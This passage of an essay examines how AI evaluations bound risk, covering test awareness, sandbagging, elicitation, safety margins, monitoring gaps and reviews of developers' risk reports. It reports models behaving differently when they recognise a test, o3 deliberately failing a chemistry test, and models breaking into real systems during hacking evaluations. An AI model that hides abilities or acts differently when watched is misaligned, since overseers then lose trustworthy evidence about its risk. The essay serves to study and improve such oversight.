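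The same design would test the sceptic's claim that the model's remarks about testing are only a habit. If the claim is right, changing the model's belief about whether it is being tested should not change its behaviour, however often it mentions testing. If behaviour changes with the belief even after the remarks have gone, as it did in the type-hint experiment, the model is acting on its recognition of a test. Researchers would need several ways of changing the belief, because any one of them may also work as an instruction or disrupt the model. The answer so far seems to depend on the model, since the same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1 but greatly reduced cheating by Fable 5.2.

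### Making a test harder to recognise

Evaluators can build test cases from real conversations. OpenAI did this to forecast a new model's misbehaviour, by having it continue conversations that users had with an older model. This is the closest equivalent to driving Volkswagen's cars on the road, but the earlier messages are still in the style of the model that wrote them. Li and colleagues had models replace up to nine messages at the end of real conversations, and found that which model wrote the original still explained 8 to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. This suggests that real conversations still differ after their last few messages are replaced, but not that the models recognised the rebuilt ones as tests.

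Where no suitable conversations exist, evaluators can try to make artificial settings more realistic. This has worked in at least one case. Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did little better than chance when asked to distinguish simulated coding sessions from real ones. But in later sabotage tests, AISI found that every model it tried could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when prompted. The later tests included the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, but the scenarios may also have been easier to recognise.

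Adding realistic detail may not help if nobody would plausibly set the task. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness in open-weight models depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions that prompted the models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated awareness, even in capable models. Evaluators can easily act on both findings, but their tests will then cover less. Some of the situations they most want to test, such as a model discovering a chance to escape oversight, are rare and strange in real use too. And if the deployed model receives the instructions that evaluators removed, the test no longer matches its operating conditions.

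Evaluators can use internal measurements to check whether a model recognises a test without saying so, and steering to reduce that recognition. Both methods require access to the model's internal activity, which outside evaluators often lack. Suppressing all test awareness can also be the wrong goal. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different kinds of remark about being tested go with different behaviour, and that a model is more likely to comply when its reasoning treats a prompt as a test of capabilities. A drop in the total number of remarks could therefore hide a shift from one kind to another.

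Even a developer with full access to its own models can't be sure it has found every case in which a model recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluation in which an Anthropic model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the test results unreliable and declined to give an assessment of whether the model was misaligned.

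## What a developer can still claim after a passed evaluation

When evaluators fail to get a dangerous ability out of a model, the developer may still be able to claim that certain users won't get it out of a certain version of the model within a certain period, but it cannot conclude that nobody ever will.

### The case for an upper bound

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out in detail what such a claim needs. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, defines a capability evaluation as a way of putting an upper limit on how much harm a particular model will do in a particular deployment. It has four steps:

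1. Choose a measure of harm, such as the number of hidden security holes a model inserts into a company's code each month.
2. Build a test task that resembles the harmful one.
3. Draw out the best performance the model can give on that task.
4. Use the result to estimate a limit on the harm in real use.

In the third step, the developer replaces each source of danger with something at least as dangerous. The developer uses a red team, a group paid to attack the system, in place of malicious users, and a version of the model trained or prompted to do its best in place of one that might hold back during the test. If these substitutes fail to cause harm under deployment conditions, the real users and the real model should fail too, apart from luck.

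The conclusion follows if the substitutes are at least as capable, the deployment stays as it was in the test, and the developer repeats the test before new methods make the result outdated.

### Matching the attackers

Redwood gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors. Such a team probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might use the model, and each member is probably more skilled. Developers can compare labour and skill in this way without a theory of how the model works.

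After a passed evaluation, it is harder for a developer to claim that a hostile government could not misuse the model than that amateurs could not. Barnett and Thiergart agree that evaluations could in principle assess misuse, but only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding the model's dangerous abilities. They expect evaluators to outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a state with large resources and its own specialists. Since states keep their abilities secret, a developer cannot easily tell how good its red team would have to be.

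This may not matter much for weaker models. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a skilled attacker has little reason to work hard at getting help from a model that is less capable than the attacker's own staff. The incentive grows if the model exceeds human ability or makes attacks cheap enough to automate on a large scale.

The evaluators' main advantage is access to versions of the model that do not refuse and permission to train them further. Anyone who stole the weights would have the same advantage. A claim to have ruled out a hazard on this basis therefore also needs evidence that the weights are secure, and in 2024 Barnett and Thiergart judged developers' security far from adequate against determined states. Redwood's method also depends on secure servers. The two works largely agree about what a claim about misuse would require, but reach different conclusions because Barnett and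 Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet those requirements.

Redwood argues that a general reluctance to do harm would appear throughout a model's training, so developers could train it away. A model that held back on only a few important tasks might keep the habit. Suppose evaluators have ten dangerous tasks, train the model on five chosen at random and test it on the other five. If the model holds back on just one of the ten, that task has an even chance of being in the test set, where no training has directly corrected the behaviour. The evaluators would then mistake the model's failure for inability.

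When Redwood published its argument, it thought models could not yet underperform selectively in this way. That is less reassuring now that o3 has deliberately failed a chemistry test. Evaluators can still look for scores that fall below the trend of earlier models, or for a model that fails easy problems while solving hard ones. Both checks work only for abilities that normally develop predictably.

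Outside evaluators can also combine several kinds of evidence. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading. This approach depends on the quality of the company's answers and of the written reasoning, which can omit beliefs that affect a model's behavior.

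### Knowing what is actually deployed

Redwood's argument applies to a deployment with a fixed model and surroundings. Real services keep changing, so Redwood suggests treating each period as a separate fixed deployment and rerunning the evaluation when conditions change. To do this, the developer has to notice every change that matters.

Anthropic missed a gap in its safeguards for eleven months. Its classifiers are supposed to stop models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Contractors are a narrower group than the public, which probably limited the danger. But any assessment that assumed the classifiers were on was wrong about those chats, however good its capability tests were.

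Models with published weights have no fixed deployment. Redwood acknowledges that a developer probably cannot assemble a red team equivalent to the entire machine-learning research community, which will keep finding better ways to train and use a model.

### Testing again in time

If the developer controls the model, its red team can read the same published research as a lone attacker and repeat the evaluation with the new techniques, so it does not have to anticipate future methods. This works less well against an attacker who develops better methods privately.

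New models also need new tests, and an evaluation done only at public release does not cover the period before it. In a progress report, METR (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for misalignment than assessments of a single model at release. A company-wide assessment can include unreleased models and models that staff already use.

Between tests, developers rely on warning signs, which are easier abilities they expect to appear before dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The dangerous ability may follow the warning sign so closely that it appears before the next test, or the two may appear together because the same advance produced both. For example, a better elicitation method could improve performance on the easy and the dangerous task at once.

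### Hazards that nobody thought to test

A red team can be better than every attacker at the tasks it attempts and still miss a hazard it does not test for. For example, Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might recognise a biological threat that people have overlooked. Models can also learn from the material they are given during a task, so a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks while attempting the whole task.

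Anthropic's August 2026 risk report bases its case on misalignment on eight main claims, one of which is that its analysis of possible threats is sufficient. Better elicitation on known threats cannot establish that claim, just as TEPCO's 145 simulations could not reveal an earthquake source missing from the company's list. Developers need other evidence, such as independent attempts to find new threats and records of incidents that surprised them.

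No list of hazards is certain to be complete, for AI or for aircraft. A developer therefore cannot claim that a model is safe in every respect, but may still be able to claim that a specific group of users cannot carry out a specific dangerous task with it.

### Fresh tasks instead of fresh specimens

After the Comet accidents, British rules required fatigue tests to use cabins that had not already been through strength tests. AI developers can meet the literal requirement with almost no effort, because copies of a model are identical and running one does not wear it out or strengthen it.

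However, the tasks can lose their value if the questions were in the model's training data, because its score may then reflect memory more than skill. On a capability test, this usually makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer error, but on a test of behaviour it makes the model look safer than it is. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

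De Havilland's overloads improved the test cabin but not the cabins in service. Training, however, changes the model that goes into service, so the improvement may be partly real. To find out whether it extends beyond the benchmark, evaluators need new tasks that differ from those used in training, and the developer has to keep the new tasks out of later training.

### Staying inside the tested range

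Thiokol's engineers did not want to launch with the seals colder than on any earlier flight. A developer can similarly limit its claim by stating the conditions under which it applies. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company said the same assessment held for future models within a specified scope.

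If a claim has a precise scope, people can tell when they need new evidence. For example, a developer might claim that, as of a given date, people with undergraduate training in biology cannot complete a named laboratory task using one version of its model and the tools offered on its own service. If the developer then adds a new tool or publishes the weights, the claim no longer applies.

The shuttle's engineers could state the limit as a single temperature, but the conditions a model runs in have no natural order. Almost any product update creates a combination of conditions that nobody has tested, so a rule against untested combinations would stop almost every release. When there is reason to think a change matters, the burden of proof should fall on those who want to go ahead, as with the shuttle. Experiments have given reason to think that longer running times, better agent software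 and further training matter.

OpenAI followed a rule of this kind in August 2026. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the company paused parts of Astra's development after internal evaluations found significant progress in coding and hacking. It did so before the tests that convinced it Astra had reached the critical level. TEPCO, by contrast, kept its old design level while experts studied the new estimate.

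### Why benchmark points make a poor margin

De Havilland could say its Comet cabin held twice the working pressure, because pressure was measured in the same unit in the test and in flight. A builder who puts a plant 2 m above the expected flood knows the water must rise another 2 m to reach it. Such margins can mislead, as the Comet's did when engineers took the cabin's strength under pressure as a guide to its fatigue life. But an engineer can at least say what would use them up.

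The size of a gap in benchmark points depends on the questions. Suppose that the chance of a correct answer follows the logistic curve that statisticians used for the shuttle's O-rings:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*))

Here *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the difficulty of the questions, both on the same hypothetical scale. In this example, the model has an ability of 2, and a dangerous task requires an ability of 4.

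| Test | Difficulty (*d*) | Model's score | Score at the dangerous level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | −2 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 points |
| Easy | 0 | 88.1% | 98.2% | 10.1 points |
| Hard | 4 | 11.9% | 50.0% | 38.1 points |
| Very hard | 8 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1.6 points |

The model is equally far from the dangerous level in every row, yet the gap ranges from 1.6 to 38.1 points. A rule that required a 10-point margin would clear the model on only two of these tests. The gap nearly vanishes when scores approach zero or 100%. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report of that name, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability had become saturated by August 2026, meaning that models scored too near the top for the tests to distinguish between them.

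Even a developer that knew its model's exact ability would still have to find out what level of ability is dangerous. TEPCO knew that water above 10 m would reach the ground around its reactors, but nobody knows what benchmark score corresponds to being able to help build a new weapon.

Time is a more useful unit for a safety margin. At AISI's February 2026 rate, the length of hacking task that leading models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, which means it grows about 2.4-fold in six months. A developer that tests its newest model every six months would need that model to handle only tasks up to about 40% as long as the dangerous ones, just to allow for progress between tests.

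The margin would also need an allowance for weak elicitation. AISI's estimate of the longest task that models could handle rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when it gave them a larger token budget. A developer that had used the smaller budget would need a further factor of 7, making about 17 in all. This calculation is rough because the factor of 7 comes from one set of tasks and the growth rate may change, but the developer can still use it to see what the margin is for and which measurements would improve it.

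Some developers' frameworks instead use "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the benefit of better algorithms. This measure has a definite unit, but, as Barnett and Thiergart object, there is little evidence about how much effective compute separates the warning signs from the dangerous ability.

### Protection if the limit is exceeded

Onagawa survived partly because its ground was much higher than the original tsunami estimate, and Fukushima Daini survived partly because a power line still worked after the water exceeded the forecast. AI developers can similarly use protections that still work if a model turns out to be more capable than its tests suggested. They can filter dangerous requests, watch for misuse, release the model to a few users first and withdraw it if something goes wrong.

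A developer's filters, its monitoring and its power to withdraw a model can share a weakness, as Fukushima Daiichi's generators did. If someone steals the weights, the developer loses all three at once. Securing the weights therefore matters more than adding another filter, which a thief could also remove.

Monitoring can also be slow. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 records of hacking evaluations that found three incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into real systems. The scan missed a set of records containing a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August 2026, seven months after it happened. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. Such monitoring can limit harm that develops slowly, but not harm that is irreversible by the time anyone reads the record.

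Coverage may also have gaps. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says the document includes an instance of agents with access to sensitive resources running without monitoring or restrictions.

These safeguards need testing even while a model seems harmless. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model can cause a certain disaster and, if it can, a 50% chance that its safeguards would fail. The risk of disaster is then 1%. If the model's successor can certainly cause the disaster and the safeguards are no better, the risk rises to 50%.

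### Where the comparison with engineering breaks down

Testing a model is far easier than testing an aircraft. De Havilland had two cabin sections to test, and the shuttle's managers had 24 flights to learn from. A developer can run thousands of identical copies under different conditions, search hundreds of millions of records of past use, and withdraw a model from its own service without recalling anything from customers. It can also remove one safeguard at a time to see how much each contributes. People could therefore reasonably expect more of AI developers than of de Havilland.

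It is harder to draw conclusions from tests of AI systems than from tests of aircraft. Aircraft engineers now have formulas for the growth of cracks that they can check on samples of the same metal. Cotra writes that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether more powerful AI systems would try to escape human control, and that this uncertainty makes it hard to limit the risk confidently even for the next few months. AI evaluators today are closer to de Havilland's engineers in 1953, who had very little experience of fatigue in pressure cabins.

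People also search for conditions that the tests missed, which makes misuse different from hazards such as cold weather and earthquakes. Suppose that a model's safeguards fail on one kind of request in 10,000. Evaluators who try 3,000 kinds at random have a 70% chance of missing it. If users also chose at random, the failure would be rare. But an attacker who finds the weakness can use it every time and tell others. A failure rate measured on ordinary requests therefore does not predict the rate among attackers.

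Such searches happen. Anthropic (2026) says that between December 2025 and August 2026 it disrupted malicious operations in seven areas, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. Developers can also pay outsiders to look for weaknesses and then fix what they find, whereas engineers have no comparable way to find out how large the sea's largest wave will be.

### What METR accepted in Anthropic's risk reports

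In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low, up from very low in February. The rating covered models up to mid-July. METR reviewers assessed the report's argument in October, using only Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted their review but did neither.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought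 Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The grounds for reassurance matter because models are becoming more capable. If safeguards and training had provided most of the reassurance, it might have carried over to a stronger model that also had them. Reassurance based on a model's lack of ability weakens as models improve. In terms of the example above, METR was relying on the 2% and had less confidence in the 50%.

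METR had reached a similar verdict on another part of Anthropic's February report, the argument that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) accepted the conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented. It objected that Anthropic's staff survey was too small and too coarse, and that the summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion because of its own evaluations of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. The second reason is an operating record, and like other such records it covers only the uses people have tried and reported.

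The August version of that argument had a much thinner margin. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public report with the private version it showed METR. The public report said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

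A margin of 0.03 is useful only if the measurement is more precise than that. METR separately estimated how much faster Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025, using the company's version of an index based on benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the rate at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices of method produced figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The index measures all improvement in the models, including any not caused by AI, so the 1.9 is not the same quantity as the 1.97, but the range shows how much the choice of method alone can change an estimate of acceleration.

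METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These views are compatible because a warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger. But if the models had crossed it, Anthropic could no longer count the distance to the threshold as part of its margin.

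Outsiders cannot fully check METR's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep competitors from getting information that could speed up their work. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge it. Without that evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement, much as shuttle managers had to trust the summaries that reached them.

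### The higher biology threshold

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models* describes the lower one, which a model reaches if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain and then use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed it. The higher threshold concerns new kinds of weapon, which Anthropic's February 2026 report treats as a separate threat.

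In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a step change in advance. Both views can be right, because the tests could be accurate about Mythos 5.2 and still give no warning if a successor suddenly gained the ability. Anthropic's August report lists sudden changes in ability with scale among the limitations of its argument about misalignment.

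The higher threshold is also unusually hard to test. Evaluators can check a model's instructions for a known process against what experts have already done, but for a new weapon they have no correct answer to compare with and no safe way to test whether the design works. They also lack good examples for fine-tuning, which the password experiments showed to be important. They therefore have to test the model on harmless research problems and judge how far its skill at those would carry over to weapon design.

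Scientists disagree about how much protection the physical work provides. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, meaning practical skill that people cannot easily learn from written instructions. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His success shows that a determined person can overcome the barrier, though making an explosive differs from growing a virus. The trial with 153 beginners found that models helped little in the laboratory, but this is weak evidence about the trained scientists most likely to attempt something new.

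A company's judgement that a model lacks a dangerous capability also influences how strictly it guards that model. Anthropic said that its 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. According to the radio station WDBO, the company therefore gave them less stringent safeguards, aimed mostly at beginners. If the judgement was wrong, the safeguards were weakest against sophisticated users, who could do the most with the models.

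### What the companies' frameworks commit them to

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have a framework that links the results of capability tests to safeguards. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart found that the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks explicitly included a safety buffer between warning signs and dangerous abilities. OpenAI's framework and a later version of Anthropic's depended on one implicitly. All of them therefore relied on dangerous abilities arriving long enough after the warning signs for the company to respond.

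Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports, which also cover some unreleased models. In the August report, the company's premise about elicitation is that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, though it acknowledges that they may have stronger ones than it believes. It also announces changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons. Revising a threshold can be sensible when evaluators learn that it measured the wrong thing. But NASA also revised its standard for the shuttle's seals after seeing the damage, so a developer should show how its models would have fared under both the old and new thresholds.

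Companies also differ over what to do when they cannot rule out a hazard. OpenAI's framework calls for stronger safeguards at its critical level, even during development. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes objections from a critic, Nathan Calvin, who says the third version of Anthropic's framework drops the company's earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility.

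Flexibility has some merit while the measurements are so imprecise. With an automatic limit at a factor of 2, the choice of statistical method could decide whether Anthropic had to stop. But the imprecision also makes it easy for a company under commercial pressure to choose the reassuring estimate. The company could reduce that danger by committing, before the tests begin, to a method of analysis and to what it will do if the result is inconclusive.
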